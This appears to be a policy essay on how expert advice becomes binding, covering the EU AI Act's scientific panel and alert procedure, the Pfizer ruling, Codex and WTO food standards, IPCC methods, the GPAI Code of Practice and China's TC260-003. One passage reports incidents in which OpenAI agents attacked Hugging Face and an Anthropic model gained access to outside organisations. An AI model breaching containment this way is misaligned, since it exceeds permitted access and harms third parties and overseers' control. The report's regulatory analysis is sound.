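In the US universal service fund, advice binds unless the regulator rejects it. The fund subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the fund, and that percentage exceeded a third in 2025. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates each quarter's costs and the revenue available to cover them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the resulting percentage, and the figures take effect if it takes no further action within 14 days.

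Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that this arrangement let a private company set a tax, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled the scheme unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC, not the company, decides what carriers pay. The company makes its estimates under the FCC's rules, and the FCC can revise or reject them. On that reasoning, a regulator that could have rejected a proposal has made the decision itself, even if it approved the proposal by taking no action for two weeks.

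Congress could use the same design for AI. A testing body's figure, such as the score at which a model needs extra security, could apply automatically unless an agency rejected it. But a tester who judges whether a model is dangerous has far more discretion than the universal service company, which mostly makes calculations using a method the FCC prescribes. A court might doubt that an agency that never reviewed the tester's judgement was really in charge.

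### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's AI Act lets a panel of experts formally warn the AI Office, and it requires the office to deal with the warning. The panel also helps to develop tests, advises on which models pose systemic risks, and supports national authorities that ask for help, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the abilities of the most capable models and could harm people or markets across the EU. The panel's first members joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

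*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway should have one to three members, and nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The European Commission can leave a country out if it has no suitable applicant, or if including it would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

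All 60 seats are now full, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair. The European Commission's list of members includes at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries, and 49 members come from the EU, Iceland or Norway. The other 11 include two Americans, two Canadians and one Chinese national. One of the Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel.

The quotas drew criticism before the Commission had chosen anyone. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote that member states had forced the quotas on the Commission, which needed their approval for its regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use its exception freely and to choose specialists, younger researchers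 and outside evaluators over generalists.

Malta and Cyprus each got a seat, so the Commission did not use the exception in the way Zenner hoped. But it did appoint evaluators, including Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the safety research group FAR.AI. It is impossible to judge whether the quotas kept better candidates off the panel without knowing whom the Commission turned down.

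The quotas also have some merit. National authorities will use the panel's advice, and an alert about an American model could start a trade dispute in which every member state has something to lose. Governments may be more willing to stand behind a panel that includes their own nationals. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the quotas trade some credibility for legitimacy, which is probably more worthwhile on a panel of 60 than it would be on a panel of ten.

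### Independent of whom

Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. They must publish declarations of interest. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

People disagreed about how strict these rules should be. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission should avoid any conflict of interest. Zenner thought this unrealistic, because many of the best researchers have had grants or testing contracts from industry. He would accept such ties as long as enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

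Apollo, which Hobbhahn co-founded, signed its agreement with OpenAI in November, five months after he joined the panel. The 2025 regulation covers contracts between a provider and a panel member, but it is unclear whether it also covers contracts with an organisation the member co-founded. The agreement doesn't show that Hobbhahn has done anything wrong, and readers can consult his declaration. The rules are stricter when the Commission hires someone to evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then requires the Commission to consider shared management or staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

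The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints the members and the chair and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Members this close to the AI Office may hesitate to send it unwelcome warnings.

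### An alert about Kestrel

Suppose Kestrel's developer has released the model in the EU without notifying the Commission of a systemic risk, because the developer used less computing power than the amount at which the law presumes one. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model can still be classed as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are high enough. The developer must assess and reduce the risks Kestrel poses only if the model is classed this way.

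#### Suspicion

A member of the panel runs the simulated network attack, and Kestrel succeeds in four of ten attempts. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. Four successes would not prove either, but the panel does not need proof to issue an alert.

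Members can start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. They would probably do so unpaid, because the regulation provides fees only for tasks the office has requested.

#### Documents

The members would like to see the developer's own test results. The panel can't demand them, but one member, the rapporteur for the task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise this, and the rapporteur must show that the work can't be done without the results. Since the secretariat must appoint the rapporteur, members who act on their own initiative appear to need the Commission's cooperation before they can ask.

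When the scientific panel asks for a developer's documents, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to agree. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the European Commission may send the developer a request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, and the developer must answer. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may then read the documents, so the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing what may be the best evidence for it.

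#### The vote

An alert needs a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. Abstaining or missing the vote therefore has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure can include a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. If that applied to alerts, a majority would be much easier to reach.

The panel's alert to the AI Office includes a contact at the developer, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons.

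#### The AI Office's assessment

The office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

If the office disagrees with the panel, it only has to close the alert. The 2025 regulation does not require it to explain the closure to the panel, the Board or the public, even though the alert comes from 31 members. This is odd, because the same regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents from 20 members, and when it refuses a national authority the panel's help.

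The office may have good reason not to explain itself publicly. It may hold confidential evidence that the panel lacks, or already be investigating the developer, and a public explanation could reveal this. But neither reason justifies withholding the explanation from the panel's members, who have all signed confidentiality agreements.

#### Information and evaluation

If the office does take the alert seriously, it will probably begin by having the Commission request information. Providers that ignore such a request or answer it misleadingly risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq.

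If the answers are not enough, the office can test the model itself after consulting the Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives a qualified alert as a particular reason to evaluate a model already classed as a systemic risk. Kestrel is not yet classed as one, so the office would be checking whether the developer had broken the law, for example by failing to notify the Commission.

The 2026 regulation gives the Commission much better access than anything OpenAI offered its assessors in November. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers are trying. It can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call, so the members who raised the alarm could run the tests. However, the Commission must check that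 this doesn't compromise their other work on the panel.

#### Designation

The Commission may then designate Kestrel as a model with systemic risk, which would put it on a public list. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. Article 52 mentions only alerts about concrete risks, not alerts that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. This looks like a drafting slip and should matter little, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

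If the evaluation raises serious concern, *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Once the office decides to launch any measures, three panel members must advise on them, so the panel keeps a role after its alert.

Nearly every power in this sequence is optional, because the text uses the word "may". The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's introductory text, is firmer and describes alerts as ones "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A recital can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it can't make an optional power mandatory. An alert therefore creates a duty to consider it within two weeks. That is more than AISI or CAISI is guaranteed, but less than a comply-or-explain duty, and less even than the 90-day letter that the American safety board receives.

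### The panel's part in enforcement since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and, according to Mondaq, sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. Some concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models, and others copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, put the number at about 20 in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, and said that about 10 companies had received the safety requests. There is no public sign that the panel, then less than three months old, contributed to these requests.

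On 9 October the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to the office's requests to the two companies. The office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

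This required neither an alert nor the votes of 20 members. The panel has no right to question OpenAI, but once the office adopts a panel member's question, the company risks a fine for a misleading answer. This route may prove more useful than the alert, because the office loses nothing by accepting a good question. The panel's influence is harder to establish, because the Commission has not disclosed which questions came from the panel, and the office's own staff could easily have thought of the ones the Commission describes.

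When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, it was still scoping its first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. An alert about a model that its developer uses only internally could face the same objection.

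No qualified alert is public as of early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the panel has not issued one. The panel sends alerts through a secure channel, and the regulation does not explicitly include them in its list of documents that the secretariat must publish. The list does include the panel's "opinions or recommendations", which might cover an alert, but with an exception for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests. Even the company concerned might not see the alert, since its right to consult the Commission's file excludes the panel's internal documents.

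Apollo negotiated a right to tell the public when OpenAI withholds something from it, but the panel has no such right against the AI Office. If the office closed the Kestrel alert, the 34 members who voted for the alert would have to work out how much they could say publicly without breaking confidentiality.

### The Pfizer rule

EU courts have sometimes required an institution to explain why it rejected expert advice, even though the advice was not binding. In 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster, because ministers feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined new evidence on one of them, virginiamycin, and found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the drug, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

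In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), decided in 2002, the court ruled against Pfizer and held that an expert committee's opinion did not bind the Council. It reasoned that experts have scientific legitimacy but are not politically accountable, and that scientific legitimacy alone is not a sufficient basis for exercising public power. However, an institution that departs from an expert opinion must explain why, giving reasons of a scientific quality at least comparable to that of the opinion. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee, other evidence of similar weight, or the parts of the opinion that it accepts.

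This duty is close to "comply or explain", with a judge assessing the explanation. A minister can't pass the test simply by announcing that she is unconvinced, but the Council passed it in Pfizer's case, partly by drawing a more cautious conclusion from evidence that the committee had discussed.

### Would the rule reach an ignored alert?

A closed alert appears to fall under the rule, because the panel has given a reasoned scientific opinion and the AI Office has departed from it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and the 2025 regulation treats the office's response to an alert as a decision. A court that accepted these points could require the office to explain itself, even though Article 19 of the regulation, on handling alerts, does not.

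Getting such a case before a court would be difficult. Pfizer could sue because the ban took its product off the market. Closing an alert leaves the developer's legal position unchanged, so the Commission would argue that there is nothing to annul. The developer would also welcome the closure and have no reason to challenge it. The panel has no legal personality, so it could hardly sue. A hospital worried about Kestrel would have to show that the closure affected it directly and individually, a requirement that EU courts interpret very strictly.

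A member state is the most plausible claimant, because it doesn't have to show that the decision affects it in particular. It would still have to find out that the alert had been closed and persuade the court that the closure has legal effects, but the office must inform the member states' Board only when it intends to act.

The case is a little stronger if the office never answers. Under the regulation, the office "shall" process an alert within two weeks, so a member state could bring an action for failure to act. If the member state won, the office would probably have to make a decision, but it could decide to close the alert.

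The Pfizer rule would work much better for a company. Suppose the panel advises that Kestrel poses no systemic risk and the Commission designates it anyway. The developer would have an interest in suing, and could rely on Pfizer to demand reasons as good as the panel's. It could also challenge a designation that followed the panel's advice, because the judgment requires that advice to meet standards of excellence, transparency and independence. For example, it could seek annulment because a panel member had not declared a contract. The rule is therefore more likely to restrain a Commission that is stricter than its experts than one that ignores their warnings.

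The Commission could remove most of this imbalance by amending the 2025 regulation to require the office to give the panel reasons when it closes an alert, as it already must when it refuses a request for documents. Two weeks is too short to write a scientific rebuttal, so the office would need more time to explain its decision than to make it. It might also ask for more information just to gain time. But even a short confidential answer would show the panel whether the office had found a mistake in its evidence or had accepted the evidence and judged the risk tolerable. If there was a mistake, the members could correct the alert and vote again. If the office had judged the risk tolerable, they would know that further tests were unlikely to change its decision.

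## Advice made binding by reference in law or treaty

A technical text is binding by reference when a law or treaty tells people to use it, or rewards them for using it. The engineer who inspected the balconies had no power over their owners, but the town's building code obliged them to observe whatever limit an engineer had set. A legislature that wants to borrow an expert text can choose between three forms of reference:

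- Owners must use the engineer's limits.
- Owners must take the engineer's limits as a basis for their own, but may depart from some of them.
- Owners who follow the engineer's limits count as complying with the law unless someone proves otherwise. Other owners can comply in their own way, but have to show that it is safe. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

The wording also determines who can change the rule later. If the code names the 2020 edition of the engineer's tables, a new edition has no effect until the council adopts it, whereas naming the tables "as amended" lets the engineer change everyone's obligations by revising a number.

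### From laboratory studies to a trade rule

Food safety has the longest record of what happens to advice once a treaty refers to it. The advice begins with the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent experts convened by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (FAO, 2012).

For a drug that farmers give to cattle, JECFA looks for the highest daily dose that had no harmful effect in studies. It usually divides that dose by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. If the dose is 100 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable intake is 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person. If that person eats half a kilogram of meat a day, the meat can contain up to 120 micrograms of the drug per kilogram. JECFA then recommends a maximum residue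 limit, which can be lower if farmers can manage with less of the drug.

The recommendation goes to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, where governments decide whether to adopt it. The commission's standards are voluntary and need national legislation to be enforceable, according to its *About Codex texts*. For decades governments formally notified the commission of the standards they accepted.

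In January 1995 the new World Trade Organization (WTO) gave these standards legal consequences. Article 3 of its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) gives governments three options. A government can adopt a food safety rule that conforms to the international standard, which the WTO will then presume to be lawful. It can base its rule on the standard without copying it. Or it can set a stricter rule, if it can justify this with a scientific risk assessment. Annex A defines "international standards" for food safety as those of Codex, including its limits for residues of veterinary drugs.

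The reference has no date, so every limit that Codex adopts counts from then on, even for countries that voted against it. A government whose rule is not based on the standard must also explain the rule to any trading partner that asks and has reason to think the rule is holding back its exports, though it owes the experts no explanation.

In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex residue limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard 1995). She was right, but by then a country that ignored them could face a trade complaint.

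### What "based on" means

Farmers in the United States and Canada give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned the practice and imports of the meat in 1988, and the two countries challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996. By then, Codex had standards for five of the six hormones in dispute. In *EC – Hormones*, the WTO panel that first heard the case ruled that a measure is "based on" a standard only if it gives the same level of protection, so the ban failed because it was stricter.

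On appeal in 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading for three reasons. In ordinary English, a measure is "based on" a standard if it is built on or supported by it, but "conforms to" the standard only if it complies with it. The negotiators also used the two phrases in different paragraphs, presumably on purpose. Finally, the agreement treats common standards as a goal for the future. Reading "based on" as "conform to" would turn recommendations into "binding norms" at once, and the judges would not assume sovereign states had agreed to this without much clearer wording.

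Suppose Codex sets limits for a drug in muscle, liver and kidney. A country that copies all three conforms to the standard, and its rule is presumed lawful. A country that copies two and writes its own limit for kidney loses that presumption. Its rule can still be based on the standard, though, and a country that complains must still make out a case against it.

The difference matters because Codex had adopted the hormone limits in July 1995 by only 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. If the panel's reading had stood, those 33 governments would in effect have legislated for the WTO's roughly 130 members.

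Europe lost the case anyway. The Appellate Body called a country's right to choose its own level of protection "autonomous", but held that a stricter rule must still be based on a risk assessment. Europe's studies mostly dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general, not with the residues in meat from treated cattle.

Europe kept its ban. The United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1999, and in 2008 the Appellate Body could not decide whether a revised ban was lawful, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law. In 2009 Europe and the United States settled on a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle. So the standard was binding only in the sense that departing from it had a financial cost, which Europe could afford.

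### Sardines

A related treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), covers product rules such as those on labels and sizes. Governments must use relevant international standards "as a basis for" these rules unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

A European regulation allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be sold in cans as "sardines". Peru catches a different species. *Trade Description of Sardines*, from the US trade representative's office, summarizes Peru's complaint of March 2001, which argued that a Codex standard listed its fish among those that traders could sell as sardines. The standard required a qualifying word, so the label might read "Pacific sardines".

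In *EC – Sardines* (2002), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Europe's argument that only standards adopted by consensus should count. It also found that a rule that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it. It sided with Europe on the burden of proof, requiring Peru to prove that the standard suited Europe's aims of informing consumers and keeping competition fair. Peru did so, partly because the qualifying word would stop shoppers from confusing the fish. Europe changed its regulation in 2003. A label is much easier to give up than a popular ban, which probably explains the difference in outcome better than the slightly different treaty wording does.

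The TBT Agreement applies to goods, so an international AI standard could matter in a dispute over cars or medical devices that contain AI. It is unsettled whether the agreement also covers a model that a company supplies over the internet.

### How voting changed

Codex had already voted on hormones in 1991, before its limits had any force in trade law. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, European governments objected in principle to limits for a use they had banned, but did not dispute JECFA's evaluation of four hormones. The limits failed by 12 votes to 27. Finland, Norway and Sweden also prohibited hormones for growth but voted in favour, since Codex limits would not oblige them to change anything at home.

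The SPS Agreement had been in force for six months in July 1995, when the European Union's members tried to postpone the decision on the limits until after a scientific conference. They lost by 28 votes to 31. The limits then passed in a secret ballot requested by the United States. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report, the European Community's observer protested that the secrecy "cast doubts on the validity and value of Codex work".

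Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland voted for hormone limits in 1991 but for delay in 1995. Finland and Sweden had joined the EU that January, which may explain their change, but Norway and Switzerland had not. The new legal effect could plausibly have made them more cautious, but it does not explain why China, Hungary, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Tanzania moved the other way.

Later contested decisions were often just as close:

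| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Limits for four hormones | 12 | 27 | 9 | Rejected |
| 1995 | Limits for five hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | Adopted |
| 1995 | Postpone limits for rBST, a hormone that raises milk yields | 33 | 31 | 6 | Postponed |
| 1997 | Suspend the decision on rBST | 38 | 21 | 13 | Suspended |
| 1997 | Standard for natural mineral water | 33 | 31 | 10 | Adopted |
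| 2012 | Limits for ractopamine, which keeps pigs lean | 69 | 67 | 7 | Adopted |
| 2023 | Limits for zilpaterol, a growth promoter for cattle | 88 | 49 | 11 | Adopted |

Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, contrasts the early commission, a club of senior food safety officials who worked by consensus, with the later one, which increasingly decides by majority under the threat of trade disputes. Thomas (2006), in *The Impacts and Implications of Post-1995 Linkages Between the Codex Alimentarius Commission and the WTO*, also associates the commission's link to the WTO with politicisation and deadlock.

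The 1991 vote complicates this account because it came before the WTO existed. But the trade negotiations were already under way, and delegates who favoured the limits mentioned the negotiations. Most Codex business has also remained uncontroversial. The commission adopted most of the standards on its 1995 agenda without a vote, and five of the six proposals since 1995 in the table concern drugs that make animals grow faster or leaner or give more milk, where consumers' objections conflict with exporters' profits.

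Governments' views on voting procedure have depended on whether they expected to win. The EU's observer criticized the secret ballot of 1995, but the EU asked for one in 2012. The United States welcomed the ractopamine limits that year, but said that adopting standards by vote should be "a rare exception", according to its agriculture department (USDA 2012). In 2023 it also welcomed the adoption of the zilpaterol limits by vote (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

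Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American think tank, notes that Codex abolished its system of voluntary acceptance in 2005. He was writing for consumer organisations and officials who thought Codex standards should be more than possible evidence in a trade dispute.

### Counting emissions

The Paris Agreement uses the strictest form of reference for the IPCC's methods of counting greenhouse gases. A decision of December 2018 obliges every member country to use the panel's 2006 guidelines for its national inventory of emissions. Governments adopted the decision at the same conference in Poland where four countries refused to "welcome" the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming.

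Most of the methods multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. A country with a million dairy cows, each emitting 100 kilograms of methane a year, reports 100,000 tonnes. Countries with better data can replace the IPCC's default factors with their own, and should use more detailed methods for their largest sources. Developing countries that lack the capacity for this have more leeway.

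The 2018 decision also fixes how countries add different gases together. They must use the values in the IPCC's 2013 assessment of climate science, in which a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. The herd's methane is therefore equivalent to 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments have to use the figure of 28 even though scientists published it as an estimate with a wide margin of uncertainty.

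The reference is to particular editions. The IPCC refined its guidelines in 2019 and revised its methane values in 2021, but neither change becomes mandatory until the member countries agree to it. This lets the scientists correct their work without imposing new duties on anyone. As a result, countries in 2026 must still use 20-year-old guidelines, although they may use the 2019 refinement.

Technical experts review countries' inventory reports and point out errors, which the countries must answer in public. Nobody can fine a country for a bad inventory, but the duty has worked tolerably well because a common method is useful even to governments that dislike the totals.

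### European standards that count as law

EU product law has relied on the presumption of conformity since the 1980s. Parliament and the Council set general requirements in law, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the technical details. The finished standard becomes a "harmonised standard" when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard can then presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

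Under Article 40 of the AI Act, companies can follow a harmonised standard to show that high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and general-purpose models meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove by other means that its system is, for example, accurate and secure enough. Most companies would rather follow a standard that a regulator has already accepted.

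In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that a European standard covering crushed stone was part of EU law, although a private organisation had written it and nobody had to follow it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published a reference to it, and that publication gave it legal effects. The dispute, which depended partly on the standard, concerned stone that an Irish builder had bought for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors.

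A company can therefore ask a court what a harmonised standard on AI means, and judges may have to decide what counts as an adequate test when engineers disagree. The ruling also has a financial cost for the standards organisations, which sell their texts. In 2024 the court decided that the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the case for charging for access to such standards. ISO and IEC, two of the largest publishers of standards, went to court over the consequences.

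The Commission wanted the first AI standards by April 2025, but the standards organisations missed that deadline. The AI Act had provided a stopgap for general-purpose models.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and others, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They began in autumn 2024, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

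#### What signing does

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This benefit is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. By the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

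It is also unclear whether the *James Elliott* ruling covers the code. The AI Act provides for the code, and the Commission organised and assessed it, much as it does with a standard. But the Commission did not publish it as a harmonised standard, and companies take on its commitments by signing. A court would probably consult the code to interpret the Act's broader duties, whatever the code's formal status.

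Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, still including the largest signatories, and Anthropic, but no Chinese developer. A later EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). It concerns the many businesses that use generative AI, not only the few that build large models.

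#### Outside evaluators

The safety and security chapter commits developers who sign it to outside evaluation. Under California's SB 53, developers only have to describe such evaluation. If Kestrel's developer signs and the model has systemic risk, qualified independent evaluators must test it, in addition to the developer's own staff. The developer can skip the outside test if Kestrel is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

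Kestrel's release is 30 working days away. A call for evaluators that opened now would take up 20 of those days before any testing began. A developer that intends to comply has to start much sooner. One that would prefer not to find an evaluator could start late and use the failed search as an excuse, unless the AI Office decides that the search was not early enough.

After release, signatories also give a suitable number of outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and responsibly handle what they find. California's experts had asked for similar protection, but the legislature left it out.

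#### Not signing

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, arguing that it went further than the Act. Meta remains subject to the same legal duties. Under the Act, a company that has not signed the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

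Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code, so it must prove in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. A company can therefore refuse the code, but will probably still have to measure itself against it. Like the hormone standard after the 1998 appeal, the code doesn't require anyone to conform, but those who don't must bring evidence.

The code's force also affected its drafting, because the experts writing it needed a text that the Commission would approve and large developers would sign. Early drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess. In the third draft, the experts moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. They may have decided that it did not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk well, but companies had also pressed for a shorter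 list.

### China's TC260-003

A technical text from a Chinese standards committee quickly gained force without any formal reference to it. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They required providers whose services to the public could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, but gave few details of what the assessment should contain.

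TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplied them in February 2024 in a document called TC260-003. It was a technical document and ranked below a national standard. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and sets numerical tests for them:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
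- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should.

The last requirement is sensible, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score well. But the thresholds are not very strict. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The company also writes much of the question bank.

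No legislature had made TC260-003 compulsory, but it described how to meet a compulsory filing requirement. Providers were to assess themselves against the document before filing and submit the results. Local officials handling the filings asked for the same material, so a company that wanted to launch a chatbot had little choice but to comply. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process.

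A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept most of its structure. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so the new text is also formally voluntary. The change gave the tests a more secure status and a fuller consultation process, but probably made little difference to a company preparing a filing.

TC260 works under the government that runs the filings, and it lists political content first among the risks. Officials can thus express a judgement about which opinions are acceptable as a percentage threshold, which makes it look purely technical. European standards can also contain value judgements, such as how much error is tolerable in software that sorts job applicants.

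### Authors who do not want to write law

In 1995, Codex tried to keep some of its advice out of the law. It had moved provisions on the quality of certain foods into "advisory" appendices, and it agreed to state at the front of each standard that governments need not accept the appendices. Delegates noted in the same discussion that the appendices were still "standards" under the TBT Agreement, which defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory. Calling a text voluntary therefore helps bring it within the treaty's definition.

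Two years later, governments disagreed over guidelines for inspecting food imports and exports. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report, some delegations proposed a different title to avoid unexpected consequences at the WTO. The WTO's representative replied that the title would probably make no difference. The commission adopted the guidelines by 46 votes to 16. The United States objected that governments had not had time to work out what the text would mean for their own laws.

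A legislature can make advice on AI binding without its writers' consent. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and its writers have good reasons for that, but a law could still oblige developers to assess every risk in the latest edition. Each time the writers added a risk, they would then change what the law requires. They could object, or say in the preface that the report is unsuitable for this purpose, and a careful legislature would listen, but they could not forbid that use.

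Authors who fear that their advice will become binding can write less precisely. "Some models can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks" is much harder to put into a statute than a success rate, but also less useful to the minister who asked for the advice. The law can protect authors better by naming a particular edition, because they then know which text has legal force and can be candid in the next one.

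### Speed and candour

The main argument for binding by reference is speed. The EU did not have to specify in the AI Act how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a method written into the Act would already be out of date. The code took about ten months to write, and TC260-003 appeared about six months after the rules it supports.

But a text can become harder to change once it has legal force. Governments first postponed the limits for rBST in 1995, and the proposal was still pending in 2012. A Codex report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011) shows that they also failed to agree on ractopamine in 2010 and 2011, before they voted. Referring to the experts' text saves the legislature time but may slow the experts' committee, because everyone who would have lobbied the legislature now has a reason to lobby the committee.

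The effect on candour depends largely on whether the people who assess the evidence also write the binding text. JECFA does not set Codex limits, and its scientists have been able to hold to their conclusions. After the 1997 vote, it reviewed rBST again and still found no need for a numerical limit on safety grounds, though governments did not adopt that conclusion. The experts did face some pressure. The 1995 session asked FAO and WHO for more openness about how they chose experts, for declarations of interest and for a wider geographical spread. These requests were reasonable, but the last also gives governments an interest in who sits on the panel.

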